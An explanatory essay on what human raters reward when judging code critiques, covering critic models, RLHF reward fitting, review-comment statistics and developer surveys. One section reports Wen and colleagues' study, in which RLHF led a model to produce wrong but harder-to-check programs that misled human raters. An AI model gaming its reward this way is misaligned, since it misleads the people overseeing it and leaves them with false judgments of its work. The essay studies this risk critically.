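# What human reviewers reward when they judge critiques of code

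## Code review, critic models and the question of what raters reward

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program and comments on it before it goes into the shared code. Software teams have done this in some form since the 1970s, with people as both authors and reviewers. Language models now write many of the comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer alone handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day in October 2025.

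A critic model reviews code and writes critiques, each made up of one or more comments that point to supposed problems in the code. Improving a critic requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. A common way is to rely on people, either by asking raters which of several critiques they prefer or by checking whether a developer changes the code after reading one. Those judgments may reflect whether a critique finds real bugs, but they may also reflect its polish, length, friendly tone or sensible advice about names. A critic that learns from the judgments will learn whichever of these qualities they reflect.

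### How a review runs

Code review follows much the same process at every company, though the details differ. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) divides it into six steps: the author submits a change, someone assigns reviewers, the reviewers comment, the author revises the code and replies, a reviewer approves the change, and the author merges it into the main codebase. On many platforms, the author submits the change as a pull request, a bundle of edits with a description. Reviewers read it as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and attach their comments to particular lines. The commenting and revising can repeat. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) call each pass a review round, and note that a change needs at least one round but can go through any number if the reviewers are never satisfied.

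By its own account, Google requires three approvals for a code change. Another engineer confirms that the code is comprehensible and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks style and good practice. One person can often give all three. Only part of this concerns bugs, and Google says it values review less for checking correctness than for keeping the code understandable to other engineers as the codebase grows. A reviewer who comments on a confusing name is therefore doing the job properly, which matters because such comments end up in the data used to train critic models.

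The code under review is now often written by a coding agent, a model that writes whole pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public projects on GitHub and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. It is unclear how independent that review is, because for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

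### Functional defects and maintainability issues

Reviewers' comments broadly concern either functional defects or maintainability issues. A functional defect, called a "bug" here, makes the program behave wrongly. For example, if a shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more but the code tests whether the total is *greater than* 50, a customer who spends exactly 50 pays for delivery. A maintainability issue makes the code harder to read or modify without changing its behaviour. If the same shop's code keeps the delivery date in a variable called `tmp2`, customers won't notice, but the next programmer will spend a few minutes working out what `tmp2` is.

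The distinction in this form comes largely from Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, who call the second kind "evolvability defects". They drew it because researchers often compared review with testing, and tests, which run the program and check its output, cannot detect evolvability defects. These defects can slow later work. One experiment they cite compared two systems that did the same thing, one of them badly structured. Adding features to the badly structured system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. There is little sense in looking for evolvability defects if nobody will modify the program again. Most counts of review comments have found many more evolvability defects than bugs. A nitpick is a true but trivial complaint about either kind.

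### Why anyone wants a critic

People who judge AI-written code miss bugs, even when they have time to run and test it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students with Python experience programming problems and a model's solutions. The students had ten minutes to decide whether each solution was correct. They could write test cases and run the program, and they earned more for right answers. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs.

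Wen and colleagues then trained the model further on a reward that imitated such raters. In a pilot, the raters had relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Human approval of the model's programs rose by 14.3 points, while their correctness hardly changed. Raters accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, and their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The new programs were harder to read and passed the raters' own tests more often. With ten raters, the rise in errors is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the model was small even for its time, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. The direction is what one would expect if training favors programs with errors that raters do not check for.

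A critic model is meant to help human raters find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, which takes a question and a model's answer and writes comments, each tied to a quoted piece of the answer. The hope is that raters who read the comments will grade the code more accurately, and that models trained on those grades will write better code. Developers can also use such critiques to check code before merging it. But people must also judge the critiques, and they have the same limited attention for that task.

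### One function, two critiques

The following Python function calculates how many pages a website needs to display a list. The `//` operator divides and discards the remainder.

```python
def page_count(n_items, page_size):
    """Return how many pages are needed to show n_items."""
    return n_items // page_size + 1
```

Two critics read a function that calculates how many pages a list of items needs. With 25 items and 10 to a page, it correctly returns 3. With 20 items it also returns 3 instead of 2, so a visitor who clicks through to the last page finds it empty. The function fails only when the items fill the last page exactly.

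**Critique A:** "The result is wrong when `n_items` is an exact multiple of `page_size`. For example, 20 items at 10 per page gives 3 instead of 2. The code also crashes when `n_items` is 0."

**Critique B:** "This is compact and easy to follow. I have two small suggestions. `item_count` would match the function's name better than `n_items`, and type hints would show callers that both arguments should be whole numbers."

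Critique A names the bug but then makes a false claim. With no items, the function doesn't crash; it returns 1, which is the same bug again. The crash is an invented bug, which researchers also call a hallucinated bug or a fake problem. Critique B's two points are true but minor. The pair follows a puzzle from McAleese and colleagues, who call the critique in A's position "partly incorrect but arguably more useful".

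Finding this bug is easy for a current model. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook boundary bugs in every run, including an off-by-one error in pagination. When code was wrong only because it broke an insurance or aviation convention that the code did not reveal, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the domain and the model. It is unclear whether the people who judge the two critiques of `page_count` would reward the one that found the bug.

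Which one *should* they reward? Someone about to merge the function wants A. So does a rater who must mark it correct or incorrect, since a rater who has read only B may well pass it. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later reviewer, say that automatic checks during training should catch as many errors as possible and can afford false alarms, whereas a reviewer for working developers has the opposite priorities. For the second case they give a formula for the value of a single finding:

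value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the chances that the finding is right or wrong. C_saved is the loss that a true finding prevents, C_verification the time a person spends checking it, and C_false alarm the damage that a wrong one does. In an invented example, the bug would waste an hour if it got past review, and checking any comment takes five minutes. A's true comment then saves 55 minutes, and its false one wastes five minutes plus the damage of the false alarm. If each of B's suggestions saves five minutes of later reading, B saves nothing overall, so A is better unless one false alarm does more than 50 minutes of damage. It can do that much because a developer who has met enough false alarms stops reading the tool's comments, and the damage then includes every bug the tool would have found afterwards.

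For some teams, B is the better critique outright. If a test already covers a full last page, the team will find the bug without a reviewer, but no test would give them B's advice about names and types.

### From preferences to a trained critic

A preference judgment, a rater's choice or ranking among critiques of the same code, need carry none of this reasoning. It may say only that the rater picked B. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns many such choices into a trained critic. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the basic method in three steps, which for a critic come to this:

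1. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions, and have it write several critiques of each piece of code.
2. Raters compare the critiques, and the developers fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer, so that it takes in the code and a critique and puts out a single number.
3. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the critic so that high-scoring critiques become more likely.

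The link between the number and the choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to critiques A and B, exp is the exponential function, and P(A preferred to B) is the predicted probability that a rater who sees both will choose A. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 95% if A scores three points higher. Developers fit the model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the pairs.

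Suppose 100 raters compare the critiques of `page_count` and 70 choose B. The best fit for that pair scores B higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The gap is the same whether those 70 raters liked the advice on names, noticed A's false claim, or never noticed that the function was wrong. The reward model can't recover their reasons from a single pair, but over thousands of pairs it can learn what winning critiques tend to have in common. Its score will come to track bug-finding if critiques that name real bugs usually win, or smoothness if smooth critiques do, in which case step 3 will produce a smooth critic.

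Wen and colleagues distinguish between what is actually correct, what human raters judge to be correct, and the reward used in training. The same distinction applies to critiques. More ratings of the same kind can bring the reward closer to the raters' judgment, but they don't make that judgment more accurate. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify, and treats training on automatically checkable answers as a separate method. Finding a bug looks more like a task with checkable answers than a matter of taste.

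### What studies of critiques measure

Evidence on what people reward comes from studies that measure five different things, and `page_count` shows how far these can come apart.

Some researchers sort review comments by type, which shows what reviewers pay attention to but not whether the code was fixed. Beller and colleagues traced the code changes in two open-source projects and found that 7–35% of comments led to no change, while 10–22% of the changes were ones that no written comment had prompted. Counting comments also misses any bug that no reviewer mentioned.

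Surveys and interviews record what developers say they value, and most, asked in general terms, would presumably choose the critic that finds the bug. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli's study at Microsoft, found that developers and managers gave finding defects as the main reason for review, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected.

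Records from deployed tools show what developers act on. This is usually called acceptance, meaning that the developer responds positively to a comment, either in a reply or by changing the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Acceptance also depends on how much effort a change takes. Renaming `n_items` takes a few seconds, so an obliging author might adopt both of B's suggestions, giving B an acceptance rate of 100%. A would get 50% despite finding the only bug.

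Side-by-side comparison records which critique people prefer, and it feeds a reward model more directly than other forms of judgment do. To choose critique A for the right reason, a rater has to work out without help that the claim about exact multiples is true, then decide how much the false claim about zero should count against that critique.

The remaining measure is whether the critique found a known bug, which McAleese and colleagues call critique-bug inclusion. Someone plants a bug in the code or chooses one that an earlier reader caught, and a rater checks whether the critique names it. A passes and B fails, however well B reads. This is the only one of the five that directly measures bug-finding, but it covers only the chosen bug. A critique of `page_count` that listed that bug alongside thirty-nine invented ones would pass as easily as A. For that reason, McAleese and colleagues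 also had raters say whether each critique contained nitpicks or invented bugs.

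## What reviewers write about: counts of review comments

Researchers were sorting human review comments by type long before anyone trained a critic model, to find out what review was good for. In nearly all of their counts, maintainability issues outnumber bugs, often by two or three to one.

### The 75:25 split

The best-known figure comes from Mäntylä and Lassenius, who found that about 75% of the defects identified in code reviews did not affect what the software visibly did. One of them sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering design software, took notes and recorded the discussions. They also collected defect logs from 23 groups of students who reviewed Java classes for a university course. They counted anything the reviewers agreed was a departure from quality as a defect, however small, which gave 388 defects from the company and 371 from the students.

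Excluding the few of these defects that turned out not to be problems, maintainability issues made up 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students'. The students' figure is less reliable because their grades depended partly on how many defects they reported, which may have encouraged small complaints. The company's figure, if anything, understates maintainability issues, because the researchers counted a defect as functional whenever they were unsure and could not ask the code's author.

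At the company, more than half (55%) of the maintainability issues concerned structure, such as duplicated code, functions in the wrong module, or code that could do the same job more simply, and some of these take skill to spot. Roughly a third concerned documentation, which includes names, code comments and declared types, so both of critique B's suggestions about `page_count` would fall in this category. Indentation and blank lines accounted for only about a tenth of the maintainability issues in either group.

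Beller and colleagues studied what review fixes rather than what reviewers say. They looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. They compared the code before and after each review round and classified 1,469 changes by hand. Maintainability changes made up 81% and about 75% of two samples from ConQAT, and 69% of the changes in GROMACS. The most common changes were to code comments (about 20%), followed by renaming (about 10%).

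Two projects with different languages, teams and review habits gave results surprisingly close to those from a Finnish company and a class of students, but the two studies measured different things. Beller and colleagues counted changes, so their split leaves out comments that led to no change (7% and 9% in the ConQAT samples, 35% in GROMACS) and includes changes that no comment prompted. Later papers tend to omit this distinction. For example, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives the classic result as roughly 75% of *comments*.

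The split also does not describe a typical review, because much of the data comes from a handful of heavily reworked tasks. In two of the three samples, at least half of the tasks went through review with no changes, while one ConQAT task had 208 changes.

### What Microsoft expected and what it got

Bird and Bacchelli compared what developers wanted from code reviews with what the reviews contained. They asked 873 Microsoft developers and testers to rank their reasons for reviewing code, and 44% put finding defects first. Before the survey, they had sorted the 570 comments in 200 discussion threads from the company's review tool into nine categories. Code improvements, such as better readability or removing unused code, came first with 165 comments (29%). Questions and answers about what the code did came second, and defects came fourth with only 78 comments (14%).

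Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 pointed out logical errors, usually small ones such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security. Developers and managers had hoped for more insight into design.

Most of the gap between this 14% and the 25% in the other studies comes from how the comments were counted. Bird and Bacchelli included every turn in a conversation and sampled only threads with at least two comments. Among comments about either code improvements or defects, about 32% concern defects, a slightly higher share than Mäntylä and Lassenius found. The gap between what developers hoped to get from review and what they got is also smaller than it first appears, because 39% of them had ranked code improvement first.

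Another Microsoft paper, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), makes the same point. It reports that about 15% of review comments indicate a possible defect and at least 50% concern long-term maintainability. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and gives no sample or method for either figure, so it adds little to Bird and Bacchelli's count.

Its title doesn't follow from its figures either. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments that concern bugs doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers find. The post argues that if reviews averaged four comments, more than half of reviews would include one about a defect. If every review had four comments and each had an independent 15% chance of concerning a defect, the figure would be slightly lower, at 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, but reviewers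 who raise possible defects that often are still finding bugs.

The mix also depends on the kind of file. In *Code Review of Build System Specifications*, Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2023) used Bird and Bacchelli's categories to sort 500 review comments on build files, which tell a computer how to assemble source code into a working program. The comments came from two large open-source communities, Qt and Eclipse. Defects accounted for 29.6% of them, about twice the share at Microsoft. Some of that gap comes from the sampling, since they left out replies and found no small talk. When they compared only the categories that appeared in both studies, the gap shrank from 15.6 percentage points to 9.7. Code improvement was still the most common category, at 41.2%.

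| Study | What the researchers counted | Bugs | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Defects from nine reviews, without false positives | 23% | 77% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Defects from 23 reviews, without false positives | 15% | 85% |
| Beller and colleagues | 1,469 code changes made during review | 19–31% | 69–81% |
| Bird and Bacchelli | 570 comments, including replies | 14% | 29% |
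| Czerwonka and colleagues | Comments at Microsoft, number not given | about 15% | at least 50% |
| Nejati and colleagues | 500 comments on build files, without replies | 29.6% | 41.2% |

A type of file can get a higher share of comments about defects than another type but fewer such comments per file. When a change touched only one type of file, reviewers at Qt and Eclipse left about 20 comments per 100 build files and about 60 per 100 files of ordinary production code. At a defect share of 29.6%, build files would get about six comments on defects per 100 files. Production code would get about eight, even at Microsoft's low rate of 14%. This comparison is rough because it applies one company's rate to comments from other projects.

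### Why so few comments concern bugs

Suppose reviewers of a project leave 75 comments about maintainability and 25 about bugs. The counts would be the same whether the code contained 25 bugs and the reviewers caught them all, or it contained 250 and they caught a tenth. A low share of bug comments can mean that bugs are rare by the time code reaches review, that reviewers find them hard to see, or that reviewers aren't really looking for them. There is some evidence for each explanation.

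Bugs are probably rarer than they would be in untested code, since in both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's groups, the authors had tested their code before review. The two researchers compared eight sets of review data and found that maintainability issues made up more than half of the defects in seven, though the proportions varied a good deal. One university experiment had a higher share of functional defects, which they thought was probably because its code had passed only a minimal set of tests. Build files fit this explanation too, because teams rarely test them beyond checking whether the build works. But the developers Nejati and colleagues interviewed said that most of their coworkers don't understand build systems and that a few specialists do most of the reviewing. Inexperienced authors and expert reviewers would also produce more comments about bugs.

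However, the rarity of bugs can't fully explain why reviewers discuss maintainability rather than function. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites a study by Thongtanunam and colleagues in which reviewers often did so even when the files had bugs.

Bird and Bacchelli favour difficulty as the explanation. Developers told them that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other goal of review, and far more than suggesting code improvements. Most also said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Someone who doesn't know the code can still comment on its formatting. One senior developer had seen "quite a few" reviews in which someone commented on formatting but missed a security problem.

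Experimental evidence suggests that reviewers miss some bugs because they aren't looking for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a code change with two planted security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption algorithm. Participants told to look for security problems were eight times as likely to detect the flaws as those given no special instructions. Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to those flaws.

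So reviewers leave at least some bugs unmentioned because their attention is elsewhere, and a single sentence can redirect it. It is hard to say how much of the silence about bugs this explains, because Braz and colleagues tested two security flaws, and reviewers may already be looking for an ordinary logic error like the one in `page_count`.

### What a maintainability comment is worth

Counts are an even poorer guide to value, since one comment that prevents a serious failure may be worth more than a hundred about naming. But the case for maintainability comments is stronger than it may seem to someone who thinks of review as a way to find bugs.

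Mäntylä and Lassenius argue that the value of these comments depends on how long the software will live. Confusing code wastes a little time whenever someone has to understand or change it, so the total depends on how often that happens. In the earlier example, the bug in `page_count` would waste an hour if it got past review. A clearer name that saves each later reader three minutes saves as much time after twenty readers. The company in their study had products that were 8 to 15 years old, and code in such products can easily have twenty readers. They say a firm that writes a program for one customer and hands it over has less reason to care, because the customer often pays for later changes.

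Besides the experiment on badly structured systems, they cite a statistical study estimating that software structure may account for up to 25% of maintenance costs. They also cite Microsoft's Office division, which reckoned that a fifth of its development effort should go to reworking existing code. A later study put the time actually spent on making code more maintainable at 15%.

These figures describe the structure of whole systems, though, and are little help in judging what one review comment contributes. Mäntylä and Lassenius could not follow individual issues over time, and they expected that some of the advice would later turn out to be wrong. They also knew of no research linking a defect's type to its severity or the time needed to fix it. At a ratio of three maintainability comments to every bug comment, the maintainability comments are worth more in total if the average one is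 worth more than a third of a bug comment. That seems plausible for a product that will be used for ten years, but not for a script that someone will run once.

### A critic that imitates reviewers

The mix of comments matters for critic models because human comments are the obvious material to train them on. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, describe the usual method. Developers collect code changes from public projects, pair each with a comment that a reviewer wrote on it, and train a model to produce the comment when it sees the change. The standard training objective is to minimise the average of

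loss = −log P(human comment | code change)

over all the pairs. P is the probability that the model assigns to the comment the reviewer actually wrote. Nobody has to choose between two critiques here, and the objective contains no measure of whether a comment is true or important.

Suppose the data include 100 functions like `page_count`, all with the same bug. Reviewers suggested a better name for 80 of them and pointed out the bug in the other 20. The loss is lowest when the model gives these two comments probabilities of 80% and 20%, so training by imitation at best reproduces the reviewers' mix. If developers then draw comments at random from the model, about one in five will point out the bug, but none will if they always take the most likely comment.

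A good model will learn which code changes tend to attract comments about bugs, but it can learn this only from the bugs that reviewers wrote about. When every reviewer missed a bug, the model is trained to comment on something else in that code.

Real review comments are about as lopsided as the example. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) had a language model label all 176,613 comments in a widely used public dataset. It labelled 80.07% as refactoring, meaning suggestions to improve the code's structure, and 18.60% as bug fixes. A comment could have more than one label. On a sample of 100 comments, the model's labels for comment type agreed closely with those of two of the researchers (kappa 0.88), so the proportions are probably about right.

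Cleaning up the comments doesn't change what they are about. Ben Sghaier and colleagues removed irrelevant ones and had the model rewrite the rest to be clearer, shorter and more polite while keeping their meaning. A critic trained on the new versions scored 46% higher on BLEU, which measures how much wording a generated comment shares with a reference comment. That is an improvement in expression rather than subject matter. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), which reports the same proportions, suggests that researchers balance their training data by type of comment. This would make a critic produce comments about bugs more often, but the training data would still lack the bugs that reviewers overlooked.

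Many comments are also poor training examples. Centellas-Claros and colleagues read 383 random pairs of code and review comment from a public dataset and judged that 184 (48%) could not reliably teach a model to give useful feedback. In 98 of these, the reviewer asked for no change, and more than half of the 98 were only questions. Another 61 depended on something outside the code shown to the model, such as another part of the same file. Pairs like these teach a model to guess. When the comment reports a bug whose cause is outside the code shown, the model learns to report bugs without evidence, which seems likely to make it invent them.

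AI reviewers may not comment on the same mix of topics as human reviewers. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, ran four review tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 184 pull requests that people had already reviewed. The tools commented on design, documentation and maintainability much less often than the human reviewers had. These tools are built on general-purpose models, which learn about code from much more than review comments.

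Human comments can still shape such tools if developers use them as the standard for a good review. Zhang and colleagues turned 234 human comments into tests that fail on the original code and pass once someone addresses the comment. They gave each tool's review to a coding agent, had it revise the code, and ran the tests. The tools passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests. But two annotators who read 92 of the tools' comments judged 77 (84%) useful. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check how it behaves. The other 192 inspect its text, for example to see whether a field has the type the reviewer requested. A tool gets no credit for finding a bug that the human reviewer missed.

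## What developers say makes a review comment useful

Reviewers may write so much about names and structure because developers want that advice, or because it is easier to give than a bug report. Asking developers is one way to find out. In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) surveyed developers in OpenDev, an open-source community formerly known as OpenStack. Developers said in their own words what makes a review useful, rated types of comment from a short definition, and scored real comments. Bugs came first when developers described what they wanted, but much less clearly when they scored real comments.

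### In their own words

The invitation reached 3,178 developers, and 160 gave usable answers. They had a median of ten years' experience in software development. Turzo and Bosu sorted the free-text answers into groups, and one answer could belong to several. Finding defects came up in 44.4% of answers and improving code quality in 42.5%. Appropriate language and maintainability were each mentioned in 28.1%, followed by knowledge sharing (25.0%) and better design (24.4%).

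The near tie at the top may be a misprint. The same table lists 126 respondents under the narrower theme of "defect finding". That would be 79% of the 160, but the broader group that includes this theme is only 44.4%. Turzo and Bosu repeat the 44.4% in their text, so the 126 is probably an error or a count of something other than people. If the 126 is right, bugs were far ahead of everything else.

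Although 44.4% of respondents mentioned defects, the others may want bug reports just as much. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and someone who assumes that reviews look for bugs may not say so. Developers with more than ten years' experience were more likely than the rest to mention defects.

### Rating a type of comment and rating a comment

Respondents next rated 16 types of comment from one to five stars, given only a short definition of each. They then scored 32 real comments, two of each type, from 1 to 10. For each, they saw a screenshot of the comment and the code around it, but not its type. Turzo and Bosu halved these scores to compare them with the star ratings, then averaged the two into an overall rating. They had already sorted 2,500 random comments from Nova, the community's most active project, by type, so they also knew how common each type was.

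| Type of comment | Rated by definition | Real examples | Overall | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional defect (missing or wrong functionality) | 4.50 | 4.26 | 4.38 | 0.48% |
| Validation (failure to catch bad input) | 3.81 | 4.50 | 4.16 | 3.68% |
| Logical error | 4.51 | 3.71 | 4.11 | 2.28% |
| Question to the author | 4.08 | 3.89 | 3.99 | 13.56% |
| Documentation | 3.83 | 3.63 | 3.73 | 33.32% |
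| Naming | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.43 | 3.52% |
| Praise | 2.99 | 3.07 | 3.03 | 4.20% |
| Layout (spacing, blank lines) | 3.12 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 3.92% |

The overall ratings put bugs at the top and blank lines at the bottom, much as one would hope, but they average respondents' ratings of each type's definition with their ratings of real examples, and the two often disagree. Logical errors ranked first when respondents rated definitions but tenth when they rated examples, while validation rose from eighth to first.

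The bug in `page_count` is a logical error, and critique B's advice about `n_items` concerns naming. Respondents rated logical errors 1.4 stars above naming when given definitions, which suggests that critique A would win easily, but they rated the two about equally when given examples, with naming 0.04 stars ahead.

Across the 15 comment types in the full table, the published averages give a rough correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match) between how developers rate a type and how they score an example of it. The correlation drops to about 0.25 without praise and layout, which scored near the bottom both times. For the other 13 types, then, what developers say about a type is a poor guide to how they will score an example.

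Some of the gap arises because halving scores from a 1-to-10 scale puts them on a scale of 0.5 to 5, which lowers them slightly. Converting them to a scale of 1 to 5 instead raises the score for the examples of logical errors from 3.71 to 3.85, still well below 4.51.

The choice of examples matters more. With about 160 respondents, chance differences between them would shift an average by only about 0.1, but each type had just two examples. If the two logical errors were mild, their score is a poor guide to logical errors in general, and surveying more developers would not help. Turzo and Bosu note that the scores for these examples varied a lot and suggest that some respondents thought the errors were not severe, which would be a sensible reason for a low score. People probably think of a serious failure when they read "logical error", but most of the logical errors that Bird and Bacchelli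 found in Microsoft's reviews were small.

The survey also made bug reports easier to appreciate than usual. Turzo and Bosu chose examples that clearly stated what needed changing and showed the relevant code. They excluded comments that raised invalid concerns, reasoning that such comments have no value. Respondents therefore had little reason to doubt that a reported bug was real. Someone judging a critic's output can't assume this, and these ratings don't show how well people tell real bugs from invented ones.

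Stars are also a poor measure of how much more valuable one comment is than another. Comments about functional defects average 4.38 stars, and comments about documentation average 3.73. Two documentation comments therefore have more stars in total than one report of missing functionality, but few developers would prefer them to that report.

### How many of the comments were about bugs

The 0.48% in the table covers only missing or wrongly built functionality, which often needs a large fix. Validation, logical errors and several other types also count as functional. Turzo and Bosu put the total share of functional types at 19%, but those in their table add up to 9.68%.

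The table omits one functional type, problems with supporting libraries and configuration, but that type is too small to bring the functional share up to 19%. The listed types account for 90.56% of the comments, and another 4.24% fitted no type. That leaves at most 5.2% for the missing type, so the functional share can't exceed about 14.9%. The 19% may come from a different grouping. The paper classes suggestions to use another algorithm or data structure as refactoring, and counting them as functional would bring the sum to 18.2%.

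A companion paper by Turzo, Faysal and colleagues (2023), *Towards Automated Classification of Code Review Feedback to Support Analytics*, supports the lower figure. They apparently started from the same 2,500 comments and kept the 1,828 about source code. They classed 240 of these (13.13%) as functional, which is 9.6% of the original 2,500. The safest estimate seems to be that between 10% and 15% of the comments were about bugs. The share of documentation comments fell to 21.17% in the smaller set, presumably because many of them had been about commit messages and other text outside the code.

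### A usefulness score that hardly notices bugs

Turzo and Bosu then used the ratings to give each of the 2,500 comments a usefulness score. A comment scored zero if the code's author neither accepted the point nor promised to deal with it later. Otherwise it got the average rating of the real examples of its type, so an accepted comment about a logical error scored 3.71 and one about documentation scored 3.63. The score therefore depends much more on whether the author accepted the comment than on whether it reported a logical error.

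Reviewers who had contributed more code to the project wrote comments with higher usefulness scores. In a separate analysis, Turzo and Bosu found no statistically significant evidence that these reviewers were more likely than others to report a functional defect instead of commenting on documentation or structure. They were less likely to raise invalid concerns. Their higher scores therefore seem to come from being wrong less often, not from finding more bugs. The advantage was small, since experience and 14 other factors together explained very little of the variation in scores.

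### How the question changes the answer

*Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey, 2016) surveyed 88 core developers of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and concluded that they associate a good review mainly with thorough feedback, a reviewer who knows the code, and the quality of the code itself. A technical report, *A Qualitative Exploratory Study of How OSS Developers Define Code Review Quality* (Kononenko and Baysal, 2015), gives the counts. Of the 86 developers who said what contributes to a "well-done" review, 33 mentioned thorough feedback, 26 an understanding of the change or the codebase, 24 human factors, 17 timeliness, and only 7 catching bugs.

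That is 8%, compared with 44.4% at OpenDev. But when asked how they judge a *patch*, meaning a proposed change, 50 of the 86 Mozilla developers mentioned its correctness or the reason for it, so the lower figure doesn't show that they care less about bugs. People asked what makes a review "well-done" rather than "useful" are more likely to describe how a careful reviewer works than what the author gets out of the review. Developers presumably want thorough reviews partly because thorough reviewers find more bugs.

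The answer still matters for critics, because thoroughness is much easier to see than correctness. A rater can tell at a glance that a critique covers every line of a function in detail, but checking whether the details are true takes more work. A long critique full of invented bugs may look as thorough as a good one.

### Who is judging

The person who receives a comment may judge it differently from a bystander. In *Using a Balanced Scorecard to Identify Opportunities to Improve Code Review Effectiveness*, Hasan, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) had developers at Samsung's research centre in Bangladesh label 2,004 comments on their own code, 410 of them in face-to-face interviews. The developers called 81% of the comments useful. Turzo and Bosu list this among the studies in which functional defects made up less than 20% of comments. Even if the developers found every comment about a functional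 defect useful, about three-quarters of the useful comments must have been about something else.

Hasan and colleagues report that some developers had a much broader idea of "useful" than others, and that giving them guidelines did not remove the difference. Developers also disagreed about the value of praise, questions and advice on documentation. Ratings at OpenDev similarly varied, more for the layout examples (standard deviation 1.50) than for the validation examples (0.73). A different group of raters might therefore score the layout comments quite differently, but would probably agree that the validation comments were good.

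Hasan et al. also tested whether a colleague could predict the authors' labels. The company had a team that rated the usefulness of reviews to pick out the best reviewers, and one of its experts labelled a random tenth of the comments. An automatic classifier was right about 87% of the time, and its accuracy was 25.32% higher than the expert's. The expert was therefore right roughly 62% of the time if that gap is in percentage points, or 70% if it is relative. Labelling every comment useful would have been right about 81% of the time.

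This finding comes from one expert and about 200 comments. But raters hired to compare a critic's output are in a similar or worse position than that expert, since they usually have no stake in the code and may never have seen the project. Their judgment of what a developer would find useful can differ from the developer's own, whether or not either of them notices the bug.

### Tone, clarity and questions

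At OpenDev, as many respondents named appropriate language as named maintainability. One said, "it's not only about what was written but also how it was written." Within this group, 29 respondents wanted constructive criticism and 15 wanted respect, which are matters of manner, while 13 wanted concrete examples and 12 wanted comments they could understand. A concrete example, such as the 20 items in critique A, can help a reader check whether a bug is real, which a polite phrase can't do.

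Another respondent's recipe for a review was to point out the problem between two appreciative comments. Critique B opens with appreciation. But only 3.1% of respondents named appreciation of good work as something that makes a review useful, and praise had one of the lowest overall ratings. Developers may like praise that softens criticism but see little use in praise on its own.

None of this shows how much tone affects a comment's score. Turzo and Bosu labelled their comments before they ran the survey and recorded nothing about the language, so they could not test the effect of tone. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists politeness among the qualities expected of a reviewer and cites research that links positive comments to faster resolution. But a simple, well-written change probably attracts friendlier comments and also gets approved faster, so the link doesn't show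 that friendliness speeds up resolution.

People disagree more about questions. OpenDev's developers gave them an overall rating of 3.99, above documentation and naming, while participants in an earlier study at Microsoft did not consider questions about the implementation useful. *DeepCRCEval* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate automatically generated comments, also treats phrasing a comment as a question as a weakness, because questions often raise an issue without giving specific feedback. Three of the paper's authors made that judgment.

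A question can be a polite way to report a bug. "Does this give the right answer for 20 items?" would lead the developer who wrote `page_count` straight to the fault. But the developer still has to check the answer, which is reasonable when a colleague isn't sure, but less welcome when a critic could have worked it out. A rater who dislikes questions would mark this one down even though it points to the bug.

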